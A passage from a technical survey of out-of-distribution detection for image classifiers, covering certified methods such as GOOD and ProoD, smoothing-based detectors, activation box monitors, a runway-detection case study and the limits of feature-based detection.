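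Some of the 50 million small photographs used as training outliers still showed objects from CIFAR-10's classes. Forcing low confidence around those photographs also lowers confidence on in-distribution images. A variant called GOOD-80 therefore applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds, and evaluates the loss for the rest only at their original pixel values.

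### What GOOD guarantees

Guaranteed AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than the proven upper bound on scores in the ball around a random unfamiliar image. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this figure and the AUROC under attack. None of the unfamiliar sets below was used in training. GOOD-100 is the version that applies the worst-case loss to every outlier.

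| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Version | Radius | AUROC | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / clothing | GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| Digits / letters | GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-100 | GOOD-100 | 0.03 | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | GOOD-80 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | GOOD-100 | 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

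For house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC is almost as high as the ordinary AUROC, and the network classified 96.3% of the images correctly, compared with 95.5% after ordinary training.

Letters are much harder. GOOD-100 never saw a letter in training, yet its average confidence on them was 27%, against 92% for an ordinary network. But the average proven upper bound on confidence over the surrounding balls was 99%. The balls are large, with a radius of 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range, and the attack found images with high confidence in many of them.

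On CIFAR-10, GOOD-80 had the same accuracy as ordinary training, 90.1%. Its guaranteed AUROC of 0.423 compares unmodified familiar images with the worst case for every unfamiliar one, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean it performs worse than chance on unmodified images. For a network trained with outlier exposure but without the worst-case loss, the attack reduced AUROC from 0.924 to 0.110. GOOD-80 is therefore provably better than that network in the worst case, although it is worse when there is no attack.

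These accuracies are high for certified networks. When researchers used interval bounds to certify the labels of familiar CIFAR-10 images at a similar radius, accuracy was only 71.2%. It seems much easier to keep confidence low around outliers than to keep the right label around every familiar image. GOOD doesn't do the second, so an attacker could still get familiar images flagged as outliers.

### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

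GOOD's use of interval bounds limits it to fairly shallow networks, and its 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low even in 2021. It also has to bound the difference between the logits of every pair of classes. When Meinke and colleagues trained it on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with the settings for CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

Their alternative, ProoD, uses two networks. An ordinary classifier gives each class a probability $q_k(x)$. A small discriminator with a single output $g(x)$ estimates the probability that the input is familiar, $s(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$. ProoD combines them into

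$$p_k(x) = s(x)\,q_k(x) + \frac{1 - s(x)}{K}.$$

If the discriminator is sure that an input is unfamiliar, every class gets the same probability, $1/K$. Since $q_k(x)$ can never exceed 1, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x' \in \text{ball}} s(x').$$

With ten classes and a proven limit of 0.2 on $s$, the confidence is at most 28%, whatever the classifier outputs. Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, so the classifier can have any architecture. The discriminator's loss uses its actual output for familiar images and, for outliers, the upper bound on its output over the ball around each outlier.

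The classifier also trains on outliers, so it usually has low confidence on unaltered out-of-distribution images. An attack can raise that confidence, but the discriminator still caps the combined confidence.

The discriminator is trained as if worst-case outliers were as common as familiar images, so in normal use it underestimates how likely an input is to be familiar. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant to $g$ before they train the classifier. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds that an input is familiar by about 20. This also weakens the guarantee, raising a proven limit of 0.05 on $s$ to 0.51 and the bound on confidence from about 15% to 56%.

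The next table compares the methods using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data and a radius of 0.01. GOOD-80's figures differ from those above because Meinke and colleagues retrained it on a different set of outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.911 | below 0.01 | 0 |
| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 0.767 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
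| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.629 | 0.578 | 0.571 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of outlier exposure and nearly all of its ordinary AUROC, and its guarantee is almost as good as GOOD's. The guaranteed AUROC is within 0.01 of the AUROC measured under attack, so tighter verification could add very little. The method also works on larger photographs. With nine types of animal from ImageNet as the familiar data, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.575 against flowers and 0.674 against aircraft, with an accuracy of 97.3%. The guarantee was much weaker with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, where the guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.173.

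ProoD also has a guarantee far from the training data, where the confidence of ordinary ReLU classifiers approaches 1. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative. If at least one of these inputs keeps growing along a ray, $g$ falls without limit, $s$ tends to 0 and every class probability tends to $1/K$. Meinke and colleagues found that this condition held wherever they checked, including in 100 directions chosen by searching for failures. If it holds in every direction, the accepted set is bounded for any threshold above $1/K$, although the theorem doesn't give its size.

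### At a working threshold

A detector can have a guaranteed AUROC above zero and still lack useful certificates when deployed. The guaranteed AUROC is above zero if some very confident familiar images score higher than the upper bound on confidence for an outlier. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images must also accept less confident ones, so it may be lower than the outliers' bounds, in which case the detector can't guarantee that it will reject them.

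At that threshold, ProoD accepted 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images. The attack raised this to 99.7%, so the ball around nearly every image contains one that ProoD accepts. The guaranteed FPR@95 was 99.9%, meaning the bounds ruled out acceptance for only 0.1% of the balls. The discriminator alone did slightly better, with a guaranteed FPR@95 of 87.5%, but it accepted 83.9% of the images even without an attack. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested gave useful bounds on this measure.

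A stricter threshold would allow more certificates, but it would also make the detector reject more familiar images. For a safety-critical system, this is a bigger limitation than the phrase "almost for free" suggests.

### Guarantees that depend on random noise

Interval bounds are deterministic, so they hold with certainty apart from rounding errors. Smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee by adding random noise to an image many times and combining the resulting scores. It works with any architecture because it only requires running the network.

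Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, take the average. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the image moves a Euclidean distance $r$, the averaged confidence can rise by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{r}{\sigma} \;\approx\; 0.8\,\frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

This limit applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. It is exact only for an average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute. A finite number of noise samples gives an estimate, so each certificate has some chance of being wrong. More samples reduce that chance but take longer.

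Small changes spread over a whole image can also add up to a large Euclidean distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it a distance of 0.55. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula would then allow the confidence to rise by 1.8, which is no limit because confidence cannot exceed 1. Franco and colleagues' full detector, DISTRO, therefore also includes a certified discriminator like ProoD's.

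The median is less sensitive than the average to a few extreme scores. *Detection as Regression* (2020) shows how to bound the median using other percentiles of the same noisy scores. For example, if the image moves a distance of $\sigma$, the new median is at most the 84th percentile of the original scores.

ROSS, a detector from Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, uses the median without computing a certificate. It scores 25 noisy copies of each image and takes their median, $m$. It also measures their spread, $d$, as the median distance from $m$, because scores tend to vary more for unfamiliar images. The final score is

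$$\min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right),$$

where $t$ is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for stable scores. Only images with a median above $t$ can get the bonus.

On CIFAR-10, an attack with a radius of 8/255 cut the AUROC of plain MSP to 0.04. With ROSS applied to MSP, the AUROC under attack was 0.53. The best version, which starts from a score based on distance to the decision boundary, reached 0.59 but still accepted 82% of attacked outliers at the 95% threshold. On CIFAR-100, every version stayed below 0.5.

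The amount of noise controls a trade-off between ordinary and attacked images. Stoica and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 with GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities:

| Noise $\sigma$ | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

They chose 0.1. Their main tests attacked the underlying score instead of ROSS itself. They also tried attacking ROSS directly and found that attack slightly weaker, which is reassuring but not proof.

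A certificate for ROSS is possible in principle. At the threshold $t$, the bonus never changes whether an image passes, so ROSS accepts exactly the images whose median is at least $t$. Any bound on the median would therefore also apply to ROSS, but it would cover only small changes to the image. The highest of 25 noisy scores has about a 98.7% chance of exceeding the 84th percentile, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the samples could certify changes of up to 0.1 with that confidence. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.1 is less than half a brightness step per value, and the attack can make changes about 17 times as large.

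### From one ball to the whole accepted set

For a detector with threshold $\delta$, a certificate that the confidence never exceeds $\delta$ in a ball $B$ is equivalent to

$$B \cap f^{-1}(A) = \varnothing,$$

where $f^{-1}(A)$ is the accepted set. If the proven bound is above $\delta$, the ball may contain an accepted input, or the bound may just be loose.

Removing every certified ball from the domain leaves a very loose over-approximation of the accepted set. A ball of radius 0.01 fills at most $0.02^{3072}$, or about $10^{-5219}$, of the space of CIFAR-10 images, so even certificates around all 50 million of GOOD's training outliers would exclude almost none of that space. The certificates are useful because they cover regions where a designer expects problems.

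A preimage bound over the whole domain gives certificates for every ball it excludes, including balls around outliers that nobody has thought of. Suppose INVPROP has proved that every accepted input satisfies $c \cdot x \ge b$. The largest value of $c \cdot x$ in a ball around $z$ is $c \cdot z + \varepsilon \lVert c \rVert_1$, where $\lVert c \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $c$'s coordinates. The detector therefore rejects the whole ball whenever

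$$\varepsilon < \frac{b - c \cdot z}{\lVert c \rVert_1}.$$

The 40 half-planes stored for the two-cluster detector would be enough to calculate a safe radius around any point they exclude. Nobody has computed such a bound over the whole domain for image detectors, but GOOD and ProoD have certified balls around thousands of test images.

A preimage tool can also take a single ball as its domain. A nonempty under-approximation would then prove that the ball contains accepted inputs and show where some of them are, which an interval bound cannot do. The designer would still have to change the detector to exclude those inputs. In the one-dimensional illustration, the detector accepts the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, so it flags an outlier at 0.55 but accepts it after a shift of 0.1 to 0.45. Raising the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would shrink the accepted set to the interval from −0.4 to 0.4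 and exclude the whole ball around 0.55, but the detector would then also reject any familiar data between 0.4 and 0.5.

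## Boxes around hidden-layer activations

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) fits the acceptance region to the training data and places it at a hidden layer, whereas MSP and the two-cluster detector apply a region chosen by the designer to the network's outputs. The paper's monitor runs beside an ordinary classifier and stores the range of values that hidden neurons take on familiar inputs. If a new input produces values outside those ranges, the system gives a warning instead of a label.

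### Building and using the boxes

The designer picks a layer to watch, usually one close to the output, and runs the training inputs through the network. For each class, the monitor collects the activation vectors (the values of all neurons in that layer) of the correctly classified inputs. K-means clustering divides these vectors into groups, adding groups until another one would improve the fit by less than a fraction τ. Each group then gets a box that spans the lowest to the highest value of each neuron within the group.

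At run time, the network predicts a class and the monitor checks only that class's boxes. It accepts the prediction if the new activation vector is inside at least one of them.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons. Five training inputs of one class have the activation vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). With a single cluster, the class's box is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. The other class's box is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. Here are four new vectors, invented for illustration, for which the network predicts the first class:

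| Activation vector | First neuron in range | Second neuron in range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.35) | yes | yes | accept |
| (0.10, 0.35) | no | yes | reject |
| (0.40, 0.48) | no | no | reject |
| (0.04, 0.39) | yes | yes | accept |

The third vector is inside the other class's box, but that doesn't help because the network predicted the first class. The fourth is in a corner of the box where there was no training data, since the second neuron was at 0.39 only when the first was at 0. Separate ranges for each neuron miss relationships like this, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*.

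### The accepted set

Let $g$ be the part of the network up to the watched layer, $B_y$ the union of the boxes for class $y$, and $c(x)$ the predicted class. The monitor's accepted set is

$$\bigcup_{y} \Big( g^{-1}(B_y) \,\cap\, \{x : c(x) = y\} \Big).$$

An accepted input therefore lies in the preimage of a box under the first layers, and the classifier assigns it that box's class. Using the monitor does not require computing this preimage. The classifier already calculates $g(x)$ to make its prediction, so the check takes one forward pass and two comparisons per neuron for each box.

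*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a ReLU network this preimage is again a union of polytopes. If the box covers every hidden neuron and $n$ of the ranges include both positive and negative values before the ReLU, the union can have up to $2^n$ polytopes. Clustering inputs with similar on-off patterns keeps this number down.

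INVPROP or PREMAP could in principle bound the accepted set one box at a time, because linear inequalities define both the box and the predicted class. They would have the same difficulties with images as before. For a small ball around a known outlier, the interval bounds used in GOOD are a simpler option. The monitor rejects every input in the ball if these bounds prove that, for each box of every class the network could predict in the ball, at least one neuron stays outside its range.

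Boxes also help far from the training data, where ordinary ReLU classifiers become overconfident. If any watched neuron keeps growing along a ray, the activation vector eventually leaves every box and the monitor rejects all inputs beyond that point. The monitor could still accept inputs at any distance if all the watched neurons level off at values inside a box, for instance by switching off. Boxes give this protection because they have upper as well as lower limits, and a designer could put an upper limit on logits too.

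### No training input rejected

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor accepts every input used to build it. The guarantee doesn't cover misclassified training inputs, because the boxes are built without them.

They also prove a stronger result for boxes that have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so all its warnings are genuine. But a finite sample can't establish that the boxes have converged.

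Suppose a class has one box built from $n$ training inputs, and new inputs of that class behave just like the old ones. The chance that a new input falls outside the box on a given neuron is at most $2/(n+1)$, so with $d$ neurons, a rough upper bound on the chance of a false warning is $2d/(n+1)$. For 40 neurons and 6,000 images, the bound is 1.3%. For 84 neurons and 1,000 images, it is 17%. The actual rate can be higher, because networks often respond differently to images they were trained on than to new ones.

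Unfamiliar inputs, however, are not guaranteed to fall outside the boxes. A box contains infinitely many vectors that no training input produced, and an unfamiliar input may produce one of them. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running a second kind of detector in parallel.

### Tests with withheld classes

To simulate novel inputs, they trained networks on only the first $k$ classes of a dataset, with $k$ ranging from 2 to one less than the total, and tested them on images from all its classes. The datasets were handwritten digits, photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with results for up to 20 known types of sign. They counted any wrong prediction that the monitor rejected as a detection, whether the image came from a withheld class or a known one.

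They compared the boxes with MSP thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, and plotted the detection and false-warning rates as bar charts without listing the numbers. The thresholds did poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes, even after an adjustment for two-class confidence never falling below 0.5. A network trained on three types of clothing tended to assign nearly all the probability for images of a fourth type to one or two of those three classes. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 clothing images, it labelled about 4,000 of them with a confidence of at least 0.95.

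In one version of the experiment, Henzinger and colleagues also used the test images of known classes to build the boxes. This necessarily removed all the false warnings, because the monitor accepts everything used to build it. Detection often barely changed, because the boxes could grow to fit the added images without taking in many of the withheld ones.

The box monitor was also compared with a Boolean monitor, which stores the on-off patterns of neurons and rejects patterns it has not stored. The Boolean monitor took 17 seconds to check 10,000 digits on a 40-neuron layer, while the box monitor took 2 seconds for four layers. On an 84-neuron layer, the Boolean monitor ran out of its 8 GB of memory while it was being built.

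The shape of the region mattered less than the number of layers. Balls were too coarse because they have the same radius in every direction, while neurons vary over different ranges. Octagons, which add diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, fit more tightly but took 121 seconds. Boxes on four layers detected more novel digits than octagons on one layer and gave fewer false warnings. Monitoring extra layers helped most when the network was trained on few classes. When it was trained on many, the last hidden layer was enough for digits.

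### Tight boxes, loose boxes and resolution

The designer can enlarge the boxes after building them so that they reject fewer familiar inputs, but they then let in more novel ones. With five known digits and five withheld ones, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by about 9% would have removed every false warning. For traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they enlarged the boxes by 10% and used a coarser clustering.

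The other way to adjust the monitor is to cluster each class's training vectors and draw a box around each cluster. A single box per class can include a lot of empty space between groups of training vectors. If every training input has its own cluster, each box shrinks to a point and the monitor rejects almost every new input.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures how much space the clustering removes. It divides the single large box into a grid of equal cells and calculates the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch, called the clustering coverage. In its example, the large box around five vectors is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0], divided into 5 × 5 = 25 cells. Clustering gives two smaller boxes, [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] and [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. These touch 4 and 3 cells, so the coverage is 7/25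 = 0.28. This is higher than the 12.5% of the large box's area that the smaller boxes fill, because the method counts a whole cell even if a box touches only part of it.

Wu and colleagues also build boxes from misclassified inputs. The monitor accepts a vector if it is inside a box for correct predictions and outside all the boxes for incorrect ones. If the vector is inside both kinds of box, the monitor labels it "uncertain". Otherwise, the monitor rejects it.

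Another of their examples shows how clustering affects these verdicts. For class 1, the correctly classified inputs form two clusters, with the boxes [0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] and [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71]. The misclassified inputs have the box [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381], which lies between those two. A new vector of (0.58, 0.56) is outside all three boxes, so the monitor rejects it. Without clustering, the correctly classified inputs would have a single box, [0.078, 0.79] × [0.062, 0.71]. The monitor would then accept the new vector, and every vector in the misclassified box would be uncertain.

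Many uncertain verdicts can therefore mean that the boxes are too coarse. If many verdicts are still uncertain with finer clustering, the network may not separate its correct and incorrect predictions at that layer.

Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of τ. They used 10,000 digits as familiar inputs and 10,000 clothing images as unfamiliar ones. At most settings the monitors rarely rejected a digit but missed many of the clothing images. Lowering τ greatly reduced the misses, and in most cases the monitors rejected more digits only when τ was below about 0.1. The best value differed between classes, so choosing τ separately for each class gave better results. But tuning τ this way requires examples of unfamiliar images, and the best value for clothing may not be the best for other kinds of unfamiliar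 images.

The best layer differed too. It was the output layer for the digit classifier, but usually the fourth from last for a clothing classifier. Wu and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which layer would work best.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a score

*Into the Unknown* (2020), a follow-up to the original monitor, criticises box monitors as "purely qualitative" because they only accept or reject inputs. This also makes them hard to compare with other detectors. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) ranked detectors by AUROC and left out the box monitor because it has no single threshold to vary. It found that no detector was good at everything. GradNorm, for example, was the best at spotting digits with added noise but among the worst on digits with inverted colours.

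Yahiaoui and colleagues turn the boxes into a score by counting how many watched values fall outside their ranges, using whichever box of the predicted class gives the lowest count. The original monitor accepts an input when this count is zero. They also monitor convolutional layers, where a box on every neuron would be too sensitive to an object's position. For each channel (the output of one filter), they instead record the lowest value, the highest value and the fraction of positions where the channel is on.

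The next table compares their AUROC on the OpenOOD benchmark with the earlier MSP values. All versions include the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Boxes, penultimate layer only | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.796 | 0.835 |
| Boxes, plus two convolutional layers | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.775 | 0.880 |
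| Boxes, plus four convolutional layers | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.762 | 0.899 |

Boxes clearly beat MSP on far-OOD images, and monitoring more layers widens the gap. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, boxes start slightly worse than MSP and get worse as layers are added. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near-OOD images share small-scale patterns with the training data, so the earlier layers add noise without helping to separate the two.

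Their method divides most of the watched values by the overall size of the vector containing them, which improves results on ordinary images but may weaken the protection far from the training data. If all the values double, the divided values stay the same. As an input moves outward along a ray, the divided values settle at constants, which could be inside a box.

### What an earlier layer catches and what it inherits

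Henzinger and colleagues point out that an MSP threshold is also a box monitor. It limits the predicted class's softmax probability to between $\alpha$ and 1 and places no limits on the other classes. The designer picks $\alpha$ without using any training data. The choice of which layer to monitor is therefore separate from the choice of whether to fit the box to data or set it by hand.

Checking an earlier layer can catch differences that the last layer discards. Suppose three hidden neurons feed two logits, with $y_0 = h_1 + h_2$ and $y_1 = h_3$. Familiar inputs of class 0 have activations close to (2, 1, 0), and an unfamiliar input has (0, 3, 0). Activations of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0) both give logits of 3 and 0, so MSP, the energy score and any other function of the logits have the same value for both. A box that limits $h_1$ to between 1.5 and 2.5 rejects the unfamiliar input. When 84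 neurons feed 10 logits, the activations can change in at least 74 independent directions without affecting the logits.

These directions are useful for some inputs and harmful for others. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) splits the activations into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that hardly affects them. The second part separated far-OOD images from familiar ones better than the full activations did. For near-OOD images, some detectors worked better with only the first part. This fits the pattern in the table above.

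The box monitor still cannot use information that the network discards before the watched layer. Two inputs with the same activations there get the same predicted class and the same verdict, so a box that accepts inputs from a familiar class also accepts inputs from an unfamiliar class if their activations match.

A disadvantage of fitting the region to data is that a single unusual training image can set the limit for a neuron, and one mislabelled image that the network has memorised can stretch a box across empty space. A confidence threshold of 0.9 doesn't depend on individual images. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out training images that the network classifies with low confidence, which may remove some of the unusual ones.

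### A box as the assumption in a proof

Cheng and colleagues describe how box monitors can help verify a network's safety, even if they can't detect unfamiliar inputs. A network that processes camera images may be too large to verify from end to end, and engineers can't easily specify which images matter. They can instead prove that no activation vector inside the box at the watched layer leads to an unsafe output. This proof covers only the later layers, which have far fewer inputs than the image has pixels. At run time, the monitor checks that each image's activations are inside the box.

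The proof then holds for every image the monitor accepts, including unfamiliar ones it should have rejected. For a steering system, the proof could show that the requested angle never exceeds a limit, but not that the angle is right for the road in the image.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats monitors as part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Such arguments depend on assumptions about operating conditions, which the system has to keep checking after deployment. An input can be within the intended conditions and still cause trouble because the training data covered it poorly or the model failed to learn from the data it had.

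### Runway detection

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a box monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They fitted the boxes to the logits of correct detections, so the fitted region is at the output. They measured whether the monitor detected the network's errors, not whether it recognised OOD images.

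The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. Dario and colleagues compared the boxes with limits on the aircraft's position and angle, and with a check on four image statistics, including brightness and saturation. The shares below come from their results:

| Monitor | Network errors caught | Correct results rejected |
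|---|---|---|
| Position and angle limits | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes on the logits | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The boxes caught about as many errors as the other monitors, with fewer than half the false alarms, but still missed four errors in five. All three monitors combined caught nearly half of the errors but would also have rejected 39% of the system's correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

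They then added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images and the boxes caught only 6% of those errors, possibly because the monitor checks the logits of detected runways and may have nothing to check when the network misses the runway. For the other corruptions, the boxes caught between 16% and 34% of the errors, about the same as on clean images or a little better. But the network made more errors on corrupted images, so the boxes missed more errors in total.

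The image statistics caught every error under the strongest noise, but only because they rejected every image. On images with a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the image statistics and the boxes each caught about 16% of the errors.

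## Classes the detector never saw

Every detector so far uses the network's logits or hidden activations to decide whether to accept an input. If a dog and a cat produce the same values, no acceptance region can accept one and reject the other. Li and colleagues argue that such overlaps are normal, because a classifier is trained only to learn features that separate the familiar classes from each other. The conference version, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is a position paper but includes experiments.

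### Dogs among airplanes, cats and trucks

The simplest experiment used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. The network labelled 95% of test images of these classes correctly. Li and colleagues then ran it on dog images and scored them by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average.

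Let $h(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, $\mu_c$ their average over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages. The score is

$$s(x) = -\min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c),$$

and the detector accepts $x$ when the score is above a threshold. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ weighs each deviation against the normal variation in that direction. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input that is one unit from the class average on the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while one unit on the second feature gives 100.

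The acceptance region is therefore a union of ellipsoids in the space of hidden activations, one around each class average. As with the box monitor, the set of accepted inputs is the preimage of that region under the earlier layers.

The AUROC for dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance. In a plot of the features, the points for dogs fell almost entirely on top of those for cats. The three-class network never had to learn to tell the two apart. The images do contain enough information to do so, since networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes classify about 95% of images correctly, cats and dogs included.

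Scores computed from the logits have the same problem, because the logits are a function of the last hidden layer. In a second small experiment, a network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

### How much the features contain

These are toy classifiers, and one with 1,000 classes has to learn far more features. To find out how well those features separate familiar from unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both. A real detector has no access to the unfamiliar images. They treat the oracle's error on held-out images, measured as 1 minus its AUROC, as a lower bound on the error of any detector using those features.

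The familiar images came from ImageNet. The hardest unfamiliar ones came from ImageNet-OOD, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky introduced in *ImageNet-OOD*. It contains photographs from the larger ImageNet-21k collection whose classes do not overlap with ImageNet's 1,000. The oracle's error was over 5% even for the largest model, ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained with self-supervision on internet-scale data.

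They call this error "irreducible", which is a little too strong. The oracle is linear, so a curved boundary might separate some of the images it confuses. But fitting one would also require examples of the unfamiliar images.

The other source of error, which is easier to miss, is that the features may contain the difference but a distance over all of them can hide it. In an invented example, 100 independent features each have a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. The AUROC is 0.97 using that feature alone but about 0.67 using the distance over all 100, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the shift.

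Li and colleagues measured this effect by keeping only the main directions of variation in the combined features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and choosing the number of directions that worked best. Across four ImageNet networks, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A designer can't make this choice in advance without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

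### Uncertainty about the label

Confidence scores are also a weak test of whether an image is unfamiliar, because they measure how unsure the network is about which familiar label to give. A network can be sure of its label for an unfamiliar image, and it may also be unsure about a familiar one.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and the network's confidence is low. When Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the logit-based scores was only around 0.6. Networks were also as confident about unfamiliar images of striped textures as about familiar images, and detection was close to chance.

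They also tested 14 ImageNet models on three sets of unfamiliar images. MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy score all averaged above 60%. Larger models did better. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% of images with ResNet-18 and 56% with ViT-G/14.

Bayesian methods, which reduced overconfidence far from the training data, don't solve this. Their uncertainty about the network's weights shrinks as the training set grows, even if the added data are photographs of cats, which give a cat-and-truck classifier no information about dogs. Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian last layer with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the training classes. They found that more data from those classes made it worse at detection, until it behaved much like an ordinary last layer.

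### Keyboards, porcupines and an outlier class

If the network never had to learn what separates familiar images from others, the obvious remedy is to train it on some others. Outlier exposure does this without adding a class. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, the second term is smallest when every outlier gets a probability of 10% for each class.

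Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, using a set of small photographs from other classes as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of unfamiliar classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. However, accuracy fell by more than 10% on images that had changed in appearance but kept their labels, such as blurred photographs, evidently because the network had been trained for low confidence on a wide range of images.

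An outlier class, like the one in the two-cluster detector, is a more direct solution. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects, animals and plants. The known classes were keyboard and porcupine, and the outlier class contained images of cups and skyscrapers. They measured how well the network detected each of the remaining 96 classes, and compared this with a language model's measure of how similar the class's name was to the names of the four training classes.

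Detection worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier class.

A made-up example with two features shows how this can happen. Let $a$ measure how furry or spiny an object looks and $b$ how smooth and upright it looks, both from 0 to 1. Keyboards are near (0, 0), porcupines near (1, 0), and cups and skyscrapers near (0, 1). The rule "outlier if $b > 0.5$" separates the training data perfectly.

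| Test object | $a$ | $b$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.1 | 0.9 | flag |
| Can | 0.0 | 0.8 | flag |
| Hamster | 0.9 | 0.2 | accept as porcupine |
| Mouse | 0.8 | 0.1 | accept as porcupine |

The exact preimage of the acceptance region, which is every image with $b \le 0.5$, therefore includes the hamster.

Two outlier classes are very few, and a designer with thousands would do better. The experiment still shows that the two-cluster detector benefited from training outliers that covered nearly the whole square, so that every unfamiliar test point had one close by. Li and colleagues conclude that an "anything else" class needs examples representative of the inputs the detector will receive, and they give autonomous driving as a case where each unexpected input differs from the last.

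### Different images with identical logits

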